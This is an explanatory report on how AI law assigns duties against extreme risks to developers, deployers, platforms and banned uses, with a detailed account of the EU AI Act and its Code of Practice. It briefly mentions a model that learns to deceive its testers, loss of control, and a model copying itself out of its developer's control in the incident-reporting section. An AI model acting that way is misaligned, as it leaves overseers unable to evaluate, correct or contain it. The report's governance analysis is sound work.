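# Who must guard against extreme AI risks: developers, deployers, platforms and banned uses in AI law

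## The actors in the AI supply chain and the kinds of rules that bind them

An artificial intelligence (AI) product usually involves several companies. One trains the underlying model, another builds a product on it, a third uses the product in its business, and an app store or website may bring it to the public. A legislature that wants to prevent AI from causing harm has to decide which of these companies to regulate, or whether to ban certain uses no matter who is behind them. Existing laws differ on this, even for the gravest harms.

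Those harms fall under the umbrella term extreme risk, which means the risk of very large harm, such as mass casualties or damage above a billion dollars. Statutes in several US states use the term "catastrophic risk" and European Union (EU) law uses "systemic risk", but the definitions do not quite match. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) lists the four dangers that developers must assess if they follow the EU's voluntary code of practice: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm; loss of control over the AI; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation.

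A bank that wrongly refuses someone a loan does a different kind of harm from an AI-assisted pandemic. There is one victim, who can complain, and a court or an ombudsman can often put the matter right. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how bad it would be. Wrongful refusals happen often enough for the bank to estimate both from its own files, but no such records exist for AI-assisted pandemics. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty rather than risk, because nobody can calculate the probability or the impact.

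The boundary between extreme risks and other harms is sometimes unclear. A biased hiring program used by thousands of firms could cost rejected applicants more than a billion dollars in wages in total, even if each lost only a little. State laws in the US exclude most such cases by requiring that the damage both exceed a threshold and result from a listed cause.

### One hiring tool, from training to use

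Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into their products. A software firm with a dozen employees uses it to build a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. An app store distributes the tool. A bank installs it and uses the rankings to decide whom to interview.

The developer knows most about the model. Its staff chose the training data, ran the tests and saw the failures. They can retrain the model, make it refuse certain requests, restrict access or decline to release it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes developers as typically knowing a model's limitations but not its uses. They usually do not know, for example, that someone is ranking bank tellers with it. A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, gives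 up most of its control upon release.

The software firm decides what the tool is for. In EU law it is the provider of the hiring system, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. It writes the model's instructions, chooses which parts of a CV to feed in and designs the screen that shows the score, and it can change any of these quickly. It normally cannot alter the underlying model, so it relies on the developer's assurances about how that model behaves. Reed and colleagues add that firms at this stage are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, although they tailor the system to the setting in which harm occurs.

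The bank is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. (Reed and colleagues call the software firm the "deployer" and the bank the "user".) The bank knows its vacancies and applicants, and whether a recruiter ever opens the low-ranked applications. It can overrule a score, move the cut-off or stop using the tool. But it may not know where the model tends to fail, and NIST warns that deployers may not recognise that their use carries risks the developer never considered.

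The app store is a platform, a service through which the public reaches AI tools or AI-made content. Its operator can see how fast a tool spreads and what customers complain about, and can demand documents before listing the tool or remove it afterwards, but cannot repair it. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) separates "hosts" from creators and developers at every layer of the chain, from data to infrastructure, which fairly reflects how often someone other than the maker controls access.

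Three more actors work alongside this chain. The first is the cloud provider, which rents out the data centres where the developer trains the model and the software firm runs its tool. It knows who its customers are and how much computing they buy, though generally not what they are computing, and it can cut them off. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud also shape what their customers build by bundling computing with deployment services and security.

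An outside evaluator tests the model or the tool for a developer, a buyer or a government. It may find problems that the maker missed, but it can test only what it has access to, and it must persuade someone else to make any changes. NIST considers it best practice to separate the people who check a model from those who build and use it.

The end user of the hiring tool is the recruiter. The applicant is a recipient, not a user. Reed and colleagues use that term for someone who is affected by the AI but has no part in producing its effects. A careless recruiter can cause everyday harm, but an end user can also be the source of an extreme risk. Someone with no interest in hiring could use a different product to ask the same underlying model for help in making a pathogen more infectious, and neither the bank nor the software firm would know.

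Companies often fill more than one role. Google, for example, trains models, rents out computing power and runs an app store. Influence also runs up the supply chain as well as down it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* points out that large business customers can put pressure on model and infrastructure companies, so a big bank may get answers from a developer that a corner shop would not.

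Even so, nobody in the chain sees all of it. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge of a risk fails to reach the organisation that uses the AI. Companies keep information to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. A company may not realise that it has created a risk. And some risks arise only when the parts are combined. For example, the model might slightly prefer polished prose, the software firm might ask it for a single ranking, and the bank might interview only the top tenth. Applicants who write in a second language would then disappear from the interview list, even though each company's part worked as designed. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) connects this problem to Widder and Nafus's (2023) interviews with engineers, which suggest that people take responsibility for the components they directly control and may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain.

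### General risk management and sector-specific rules

Lawmakers and standards bodies deal with a chain like this in two broad ways. Through general risk management, they ask organisations in any field to identify, measure and reduce their risks. A sector-specific rule applies in one field, such as medicine or lending, and that field's regulator usually enforces it.

Sector rules tend to specify who must do what. Fry gives two examples from outside AI, and in both an inspector who finds a failure knows who is responsible. EU meat-safety rules require farmers and abattoirs to share information about food risks with one another, and an animal that shows signs of a problem gets a further examination. In Australian finance, the prudential regulator makes a business's managers responsible for identifying and reducing its risks, and they may not delegate that responsibility.

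NIST's framework is the best-known American example of the general approach. It is voluntary, and NIST designed it for every sector and every use. It has four functions:

- Under "govern", an organisation writes its policies, assigns roles to its staff and makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk.
- Under "map", it records what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong, including in components from other companies. This should give it enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.
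- Under "measure", it tests the system and tracks the risks it has found.
- Under "manage", it ranks those risks, decides how to treat them, and prepares for incidents, including by being able to switch the system off.

All three companies in the hiring example could follow these sensible steps conscientiously without anyone checking whether the tool is fair to second-language applicants. The developer would map a general model and identify no hiring use. The software firm might assume that the developer had tested for bias, and the bank might assume the same of the software firm. NIST notes that developers often lack information about how others may use their systems, but its answer is that all the actors involved "share responsibilities". It also leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance within existing legal limits.

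The gap is widest for extreme risks. Where catastrophic risks are present, NIST advises that "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until someone can manage them. The developer can stop development and the bank can stop deployment, but NIST does not specify which of them must act first, or on whose evidence. This is hardly a fault in a voluntary guide for organisations of every kind, but a legislature cannot settle the question by referring companies to the guide. Version 1.0 of the guide, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, is under revision, according to NIST's web page.

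*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (ISO/IEC 42001, 2023) is the international counterpart, published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers an organisation's policies and procedures rather than the details of any one AI application. Its language is firmer than NIST's, since it sets out what an organisation "shall" do to claim conformity. The organisation first determines its role, such as developer, customer or data supplier. It then sets criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable risks, assesses the likelihood and consequences of each risk, and chooses controls. It must compare these controls with a reference list and justify what it includes and leaves out. Management must then approve any remaining risk. The standard also requires an assessment of the effects on individuals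 and societies, which must cover foreseeable misuse.

As Aviso Consultancy words it, one control in the standard requires an organisation to ensure that responsibilities are divided among itself and its partners, suppliers, customers and third parties. The control does not specify how to divide them, so the bank and the software firm would have to settle that between themselves, most likely by contract, and the party with more bargaining power would get the better terms. Gardhouse and colleagues cite American experience in which software providers pushed risk management onto end users who had little practical control over the product.

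Some guidance falls between the two approaches. In February 2026, a partnership led by the US Treasury adapted NIST's framework for finance. According to Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, the adapted version keeps the four functions and adds 230 controls, including procedures for choosing AI from outside suppliers. The bank in the example could use it but does not have to. NIST mentions a "hiring profile" as one way to adapt its framework to a particular use. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has gone a little further towards naming actors. OECD Watch, which follows the organisation's work on behalf of civil society, describes guidance that addresses three groups of companies. One group supplies inputs such as hardware and data. Another includes all companies that design, develop and deploy AI, so the developer and the bank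 are still in the same group.

### Five triggers for a legal duty

A binding law has to be more definite and specify what triggers a duty. AI laws mostly rely on five triggers: the computing power used in training, the size of the company, the sector, the purpose of use, and reach among the public. The choice of trigger largely determines who has the duty.

| Trigger | Whom it picks out in the hiring example | Whom it tends to miss |
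|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, which trained the large model | The software firm, the bank and the app store |
| Company size | The cloud provider, the largest company involved | The software firm, with its dozen employees |
| Sector | The bank, which answers to a financial regulator | Companies upstream that are not banks |
| Purpose of use | The software firm, which sells the tool for hiring | The developer, whose model has no single purpose |
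| Reach among the public | The app store, with its millions of visitors | The bank, where only recruiters use the tool |

A compute threshold is the number of computing operations used in training above which a developer's legal duties begin. Training compute is a rough measure of what a model can do, but it doesn't measure how people use the model, so the developer would owe the same duties even if its customers used the model only for harmless tasks.

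Who a size threshold covers depends on the companies involved. A revenue threshold would cover a very large bank and might also cover the AI developer. Lawmakers can also combine size with another trigger, for example by placing a duty on developers but exempting small ones.

Rules that apply to a sector are easy to confuse with rules that apply to a purpose. A financial regulator oversees a bank whatever software it buys, but doesn't oversee a bookshop that installs the same hiring tool. A rule about hiring applies to both businesses. The EU's AI Act works largely by purpose. As Fry sets out, it classes AI for employment as high-risk, with duties for the companies that make and use it, and it bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons. If the software firm sold a second product that read the moods of bank staff from their faces, that product would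 fall under the ban even if it used the same underlying model as the hiring tool.

A company can also change roles by changing a system's purpose. Suppose the bank uses a general chatbot instead of the hiring tool to rank applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a company takes over as a system's provider if it changes the intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a similar rule for a company that substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest.

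Rules that apply above a certain number of users can also cover a developer that runs its own popular chatbot. A tool used by only a few hundred recruiters would not meet any such threshold, however much it harms the people it ranks.

For everyday harms, this variety is easy to understand. A rule against unfair hiring, for example, applies to the people who hire. It is harder to decide whom to hold responsible for extreme risks. If somebody used the model beneath the hiring tool to help make a weapon, the harm would have little to do with hiring. Governments have chosen different actors to guard against such risks. California, New York and Illinois place their duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The EU spreads duties along the whole chain, South Korea combines a compute threshold with a list of sectors, and China concentrates on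 service providers and platforms. These governments fear broadly similar harms, so the harm alone cannot explain whom each chose to bind.

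## Reasons for placing a duty on one actor rather than another

Economists who study accident law use the rule of thumb that the cost of an accident should generally fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party who could have avoided it most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for this rule in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) because he wanted the law to keep the total cost of accidents and precautions low. Someone who will have to pay for the damage has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the damage it prevents.

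Suppose users can trick a model into giving dangerous instructions about chemicals, and 1,000 deployers use the model. The developer could retrain it for $5 million, or each deployer could spend $20,000 on a filter, for a total of $20 million. If both remedies work equally well, the developer is the least-cost avoider, and placing the duty on it saves $15 million. With only 200 deployers, the filters would cost $4 million in total, so the duty should fall on the deployers instead. If the expected harm were only $1 million, neither remedy would be worth its cost.

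The deployers could solve the problem without a law by paying the developer $5,000 each, but each would rather let the other 999 pay, and a thousand negotiations would also cost money. A legal duty on the developer avoids these obstacles because the developer can recover the $5 million through its prices.

The developer's fix may cost society more than the $5 million, though. If the retrained model also refused ordinary questions from chemistry teachers and paint manufacturers, and those customers lost $18 million as a result, the total would be $23 million, which is more than the filters would cost.

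Whether the two remedies work equally well matters even more for extreme risks. If ten out of 1,000 deployers fail to install a filter against rude language, about 1% of the problem remains. But if ten fail to install a filter against helping with chemical weapons, someone who wants to make one needs to find only one of those ten. Even if each deployer had an independent 99% chance of installing its filter properly, the chance that all 1,000 did so would be less than 1 in 20,000. That favours a duty on the developer, although a developer's safeguard can also fail, and then it fails for every deployer at once.

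### Developers and the harms that precede release

A developer's fix to a model reaches every customer, including those whose plans nobody has foreseen. Some dangers also arise before a model has any customers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), gives several examples. A model might learn during training to deceive the people who test it. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method. A developer might use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets, without ever selling it. None of these cases involves an outside deployer or platform, so a law that binds only those actors would not cover them.

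Supervision is also easier when there are few companies to supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of US frontier companies at between five and ten, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. A regulator with a modest staff could know all of these companies well, but not every business that uses a chatbot.

But developers have reasons to do less safety work than they should. A developer that delays a release to run more tests loses sales to its rivals, while the public gets most of the benefit. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, states that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years. If that is right, it counts against relying on developers' promises, but not against placing an enforceable duty on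 them.

A small group of rich companies can also organise against its regulator more easily than thousands of small ones can. This worry has come up over a plan the US executive branch is considering for a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Lawfare reports that critics fear either that the industry will capture the body or that its rules will be stifling.

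### Deployers and the setting of use

A model that gets one answer in a hundred wrong is good enough for suggesting recipes, but it could kill people if a hospital used it to set drug doses. Its developer cannot assign it a single level of risk, because much of the risk comes from the hospital's decision to use it that way.

Testing before release can miss failures that appear only in use. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well when the company validated it but failed in hospitals. A duty to monitor its results in hospitals would have to fall on someone who can observe what happens there.

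Some extreme risks fit this argument well. The operator of an electricity grid decides whether an AI agent may open and close circuit breakers, and whether engineers can take over by hand. The agent's developer cannot install a manual override in the operator's control room. A bank whose staff use the same model to write letters has nothing comparable to protect, so there is little point in giving it the same duty.

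AI agents weaken the case for placing the duty on the deployer, however. Reed and colleagues draw on the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that a party can sensibly be held responsible for a risk only if it has knowledge and control at the same time. The user sets an agent's goal, but the agent chooses the means, which can include recruiting other AI systems and making payments. A bank that tells an agent to fill a vacancy by Friday may not foresee what the agent will do. Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible and divide further duties among its suppliers according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. Microsoft funded their work, but their proposal would add to the duties of companies like Microsoft.

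### Platforms and the speed of spread

Suppose someone makes a fake video of a central banker announcing that a large bank has failed. The developer of the video generator sees one request among millions, and it may look like satire. A social network can see the video reach a million people in an hour, and can slow its spread, add a warning or take it down before withdrawals drain the bank's cash. For harms that grow with the audience, the platform is probably the least-cost avoider, whichever model produced the material.

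A model can contribute to extreme harm without its output ever being published. Someone can ask it for help with a pathogen in a private conversation, and the answer may never appear on a social network or in an app store's reviews. To find such conversations, a platform would have to read its users' private messages, which would seriously intrude on their privacy. A site that hosts open-weight models can delete a dangerous one, but it cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

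### Bans on particular uses

A use-case prohibition bans making or using AI for a stated purpose, which removes the need to estimate how likely a harm is. The legislature decides once that no benefit could justify the use, and an enforcer then only has to prove that somebody made or used a system for that purpose.

Other dangerous industries, including nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, also combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). But an engineering guarantee rests on how the machine works, and a legal ban does not change the machine. Touzet and colleagues accept that developers cannot yet give strong guarantees for AI, because training produces systems whose inner workings even their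 makers do not fully understand.

Banning a use of AI works best when companies or governments would otherwise pursue it openly, such as selling software that reads employees' moods. A ban adds little against a terrorist, who is already breaking the law by making a weapon. It also does not deal with an agent that escapes its developer's control, because nobody chose that as a purpose. At most, a ban on some risky way of training or running agents might help, but that would be a duty on developers or deployers.

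### Why liability alone is not enough

Courts could apply Calabresi's principle without a regulator. If the least-cost avoider always had to pay for the damage, it would take the right precautions. This fails when the damage exceeds everything the company owns, because a court cannot collect the rest. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article.

An activity with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm has an expected harm of $10 million. If the company responsible has assets of $50 million, that is the most it can lose, so its own expected loss is 1% of $50 million, or $0.5 million. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it only a twentieth of the incentive it ought to have. If a $2 million precaution would remove the danger entirely, society would benefit from it, but the company would be spending $2 million to avoid an expected loss of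 $0.5 million.

Large companies face the same problem when the harm is large enough. A developer with $200 billion in assets could pay a $1 billion claim in full, but it could not cover the losses from a pandemic that cost $2 trillion. It might also move its riskiest work into a subsidiary with little money.

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. An insurer that would have to pay the full $1 billion would charge at least $10 million for the cover, and would lower the price for a customer that took the $2 million precaution. But the insurer needs at least a rough estimate of the probability of harm to set that price, and it can also run out of money. Victims would have to trace the harm to a particular model and company, and a payment years later does not help people who have died.

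In an earlier comparison of liability with regulation, however, Shavell argued that one advantage of liability is that companies often know their own risks better than officials do. This is certainly true of AI developers, and it suggests keeping liability alongside regulation so that companies still have a reason to act on dangers the rules overlooked. The judgment-proof problem is a reason to impose some duty before harm occurs, especially on a firm as small as the one that made the hiring tool, but it does not by itself settle which company should have that duty.

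### What 272 experts said about responsibility

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) put a version of that question to 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. The study covered 24 risks that an earlier project had condensed from 74 published lists.

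| Domain | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and surveillance; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
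| Society and environment | Concentration of power; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive races; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI safety and limitations | Conflict with human goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; interactions between AI agents |

Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They also scored seven kinds of actor on their responsibility for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

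Developers of general-purpose models received median scores of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, grouped as "governance actors", also received 4 to 5 on most. The people whom AI affects, such as job applicants, received 2 to 3 on most, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. The middle of the ranking is less clear because Saeri and colleagues report at most moderate responsibility for users in their results, but in their discussion they describe deployers, infrastructure providers and users as having moderate to high responsibility for many risks.

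Some experts made good arguments against the majority in their written comments. One compared a general-purpose model to a knife and argued that if the law blames the manufacturer for stabbings, the manufacturer will eventually sell only blunt knives and attackers will use clubs instead. Another gave deployers primary responsibility for cyberattacks and weapons because they hold the passwords, run the networks and respond to incidents. A third argued that companies such as OpenAI and Google can limit vulnerable people's access to a chatbot as deployers, but can do much less when they train the model.

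These opinions are decent evidence of which actors informed people think can do the most to reduce the risks, particularly since the participants had read the objections before giving their final scores. The scores cannot identify the least-cost avoider, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which precautions work or what they cost. Each score also combined whether an actor ought to act, whether it can, and whether it helps to cause the harm. A cloud company, for example, might be able to halt a dangerous training run without having caused the danger. Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values, which more data would not resolve.

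The panel also has biases. About four-fifths of the participants came from Europe or North America, and some had volunteered. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. Banks are typical deployers, so they have an interest in placing responsibility on developers. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence the analysis.

The probabilities should be treated with more caution than the responsibility scores. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments took no further measures. For weapons and cyberattacks, the average was 21%, falling to 12% with practical, cost-effective measures. Specialists tend to give higher probabilities for extreme events than experienced forecasters do. In several comments, experts also counted fraud or cybercrime as catastrophic because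 it costs more than $20 billion a year, or more than $100 billion over five years. Millions of separate thefts can add up to that total, but preventing them would require quite different precautions from preventing a single disaster.

### Models, companies or uses

People who agree that developers should have duties disagree about how a law should identify those developers, and others would focus mainly elsewhere. Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the early case for regulating models in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting, and powers to enforce compliance, perhaps including licences.

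By 2024, LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* could describe a distinct legal category for the most advanced systems as one of the few concrete proposals on which industry and government mostly agreed. Training compute seemed a good way to define the category. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that compute is fairly easy to measure and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that officials could track purchases of chips and energy to see who was building a larger model, and could roughly predict its abilities.

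Newer training methods have weakened this case. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 training operations in SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed that month. Models of this type also improve when they use more computing to work through a problem, which a count of training operations does not include.

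The amount of computing used to train a model is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computing used to produce artificial training data, or the computing used in a training run that fails and has to be restarted. A model that keeps learning after release might never have a final total. A law could instead apply whenever a model shows a dangerous ability, but that would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities.

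One proposal is to regulate the company rather than each model. For example, a law could cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. The proposal treats AI developers as more like banks than drug makers. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a medicine that has left the factory does not usually become riskier because of something its maker does later. A duty on the whole company could cover staff vetting, the protection of secrets and the internal use of unreleased models. It would also avoid arguments about whether an updated model counts as a new one, since the company could report regularly on everything it is building.

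A developer could split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that this would be easy to spot with so few developers at the frontier. A cheap model from a small company could also one day help to make a biological weapon. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for smaller companies, but argue that the leading companies would still pose risks of their own and need supervision.

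One possible compromise is to bring a whole company under the rules if it trains a single model using more than 10^26 operations. This would cover the company's security and internal conduct, but the difficulties of counting compute would remain.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, the possibility that troubles Ball and Ramakrishnan. Making models safe and keeping them out of the wrong hands can then be only part of the defence. They want resilience, "the most neglected component today", to become central, meaning that society can withstand an attack or accident and recover from it. For instance, a company that sells synthetic DNA can check its orders for dangerous sequences, and the check works whichever model the customer consulted. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor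 had already made resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks. They warned that drastic measures against a feared superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turned out to be a more ordinary technology.

Resilience fits well with rules on uses because both operate where the harm would occur. Koonin (2026), a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, argues that regulating how people use AI within a country is already under way and broadly feasible, whereas limits on developing frontier systems are much harder to verify.

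Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that the law can rely mainly on rules about how AI is used. Legislators would have to foresee what people will do with a technology that keeps acquiring new abilities, and users cannot repair a model that learned to deceive during training. Such rules can also burden far more people. Under HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025, an employer who used a language model to help draft a job advertisement might have had to write an impact assessment. This objection about burden applies to a broadly worded bill about everyday decisions, but mostly not to a narrow rule for DNA sellers or grid operators.

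The two camps are fairly close on resilience. Ball and Ramakrishnan would support massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure if dangerous abilities became common. The camps differ mainly over how effective duties on the leading developers can be, which depends on how long those companies stay ahead. If only a handful of developers can build a dangerous model for the next ten years, binding them could prevent a great deal of harm. If cheap copies appear after six months, those duties would provide six months to get the DNA checks and manual overrides working.

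## The European Union: duties at every stage of the supply chain

The EU's AI Act places duties on almost every company in the chain, from the developer of a general-purpose model to the bank or hospital that uses a product built on it. It applies to anyone who puts a model or system on the EU market, so American and Chinese developers owe the same duties there as European ones. One part of the Act covers uses of AI and another covers models. Negotiators wrote these parts at different times, and the rules in each have different start dates and mostly different enforcers.

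### A product-safety law with a late chapter on models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021 and modelled it on EU product-safety law, under which a company that makes lifts, for example, has to show that they can carry people safely before it sells them. The Commission's draft already sorted AI systems by purpose, and anyone selling a system for a high-risk purpose would first have to check it against a list of requirements.

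General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because they have no single intended purpose. A software firm that turned a model into a hiring tool would have had to vouch for a component it had not trained and could not inspect, while the model's developer could say it had never sold a hiring tool. The draft also offered little protection against someone who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen, because nobody sells software for that purpose.

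OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the draft was under negotiation. According to European Sources Online, the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. Parliament wanted direct duties for the developers of what it called foundation models. Late that year France, Germany and Italy objected that binding rules would hold back European developers, and proposed codes of conduct instead. The compromise reached on 9 December 2023 put modest duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, added heavier ones for the most capable models, and left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the model duties began to apply a year later.

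### Duties of model providers

Article 53 of the amended Act sets out four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation, including test results, ready for the authorities. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own legal duties. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the material used to train the model.

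Providers of free, open-source models with public parameters are exempt from the first two duties, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

These four duties don't require a developer to make its model safer, but the extra duties for models with systemic risk do. The European Commission describes systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The Act's definition includes serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, so it covers more than mass casualties and huge financial losses.

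Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider can contest the presumption but bears the burden of proving that its model does not present a systemic risk.

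The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers criteria such as the model's abilities and how many people and businesses use it. This partly solves the problem of models like o1-mini, which performed better than their training compute suggested. But officials have to notice such a model before they can designate it, whereas a developer can check its own compute total.

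Article 55 then adds four duties for providers of these models:

- They must evaluate the model using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use.
- They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers.
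- They must protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

A developer cannot avoid these duties by keeping its model off the market and selling only finished products. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and then sells that system or puts it into service. Purely internal uses are excepted if they are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights, but models with systemic risk do not qualify for this exception. This narrows the gap that Ball and Ramakrishnan identified with their example of a developer using a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets. Part of the gap remains because, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes, the Act does not cover models used only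 for research, development or prototyping before release.

### The Code of Practice's safety and security chapter

The duty to "assess and reduce systemic risks" is vague. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, makes it more specific. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to write a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits extreme risks, and to decide in advance what level of risk it will accept. For each model, it then examines at least the four dangers named earlier, from weapons to harmful manipulation, and tests the model for them. If the remaining risk is above the accepted level, the company must add safeguards, or hold back or withdraw the model. It sends the AI Office a report with its evidence and its reasons for going ahead.

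Signatories also agree to use independent outside evaluators in addition to their own testers, but the Code allows two exceptions. The first applies if the new model is at least as safe, for the danger in question, as a comparable model that has already been through the process, so companies don't have to repeat the evaluation for every minor update. The second applies if a company has searched early and seriously but cannot find anyone qualified. The company must then treat the missing evaluation as an added source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is sensible when few people can test whether a model could help with biological weapons, but it also means that the most specialised dangers are the most likely to go without an outside check.

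The deadline for a first incident report depends on the type of harm:

- A signatory has two days if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply.
- It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of the model or the model copying itself out of the company's control.
- It has ten days if someone has died.
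- It has fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to fundamental rights, to property or to the environment.

The company then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The deadline for reporting a death is longer than for a power failure, probably because a failure of infrastructure or a stolen model can go on doing damage while the company writes its report. The deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved, so they help only if it finds out. If the model runs inside a grid operator's software, the developer would usually have to hear about the incident from someone else.

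Signing the code of practice is voluntary. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The duties in Article 55 still bind developers that do not sign, and they must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment formally titled Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, confirms that codes of practice have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a signatory is obeying the law.

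Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse of AI agents, whereas the Code requires extensive precautions against it. Much of the EU's detailed protection against extreme risk is therefore in a document that companies can decline to sign. They also worry that providers' discretion and the industry's role in setting standards could weaken the limits on agents. Under the Code, for example, each developer proposes its own acceptance levels.

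### Duties of high-risk system providers and deployers

High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first covers AI systems that are safety components of products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices, or that are such products themselves. The second covers AI systems with listed uses, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and running critical infrastructure.

Article 16 gives the larger share of the work to the provider, such as the software firm in the hiring example. The provider must run a risk-management process, use suitable training data, test for accuracy and security, and design the system so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it. Before being sold, the system must undergo a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. The provider does this check itself for nearly all the listed uses. According to the European Parliament and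 Council, an outside body may currently have to do it only for biometric systems, which identify or classify people by their faces or bodies.

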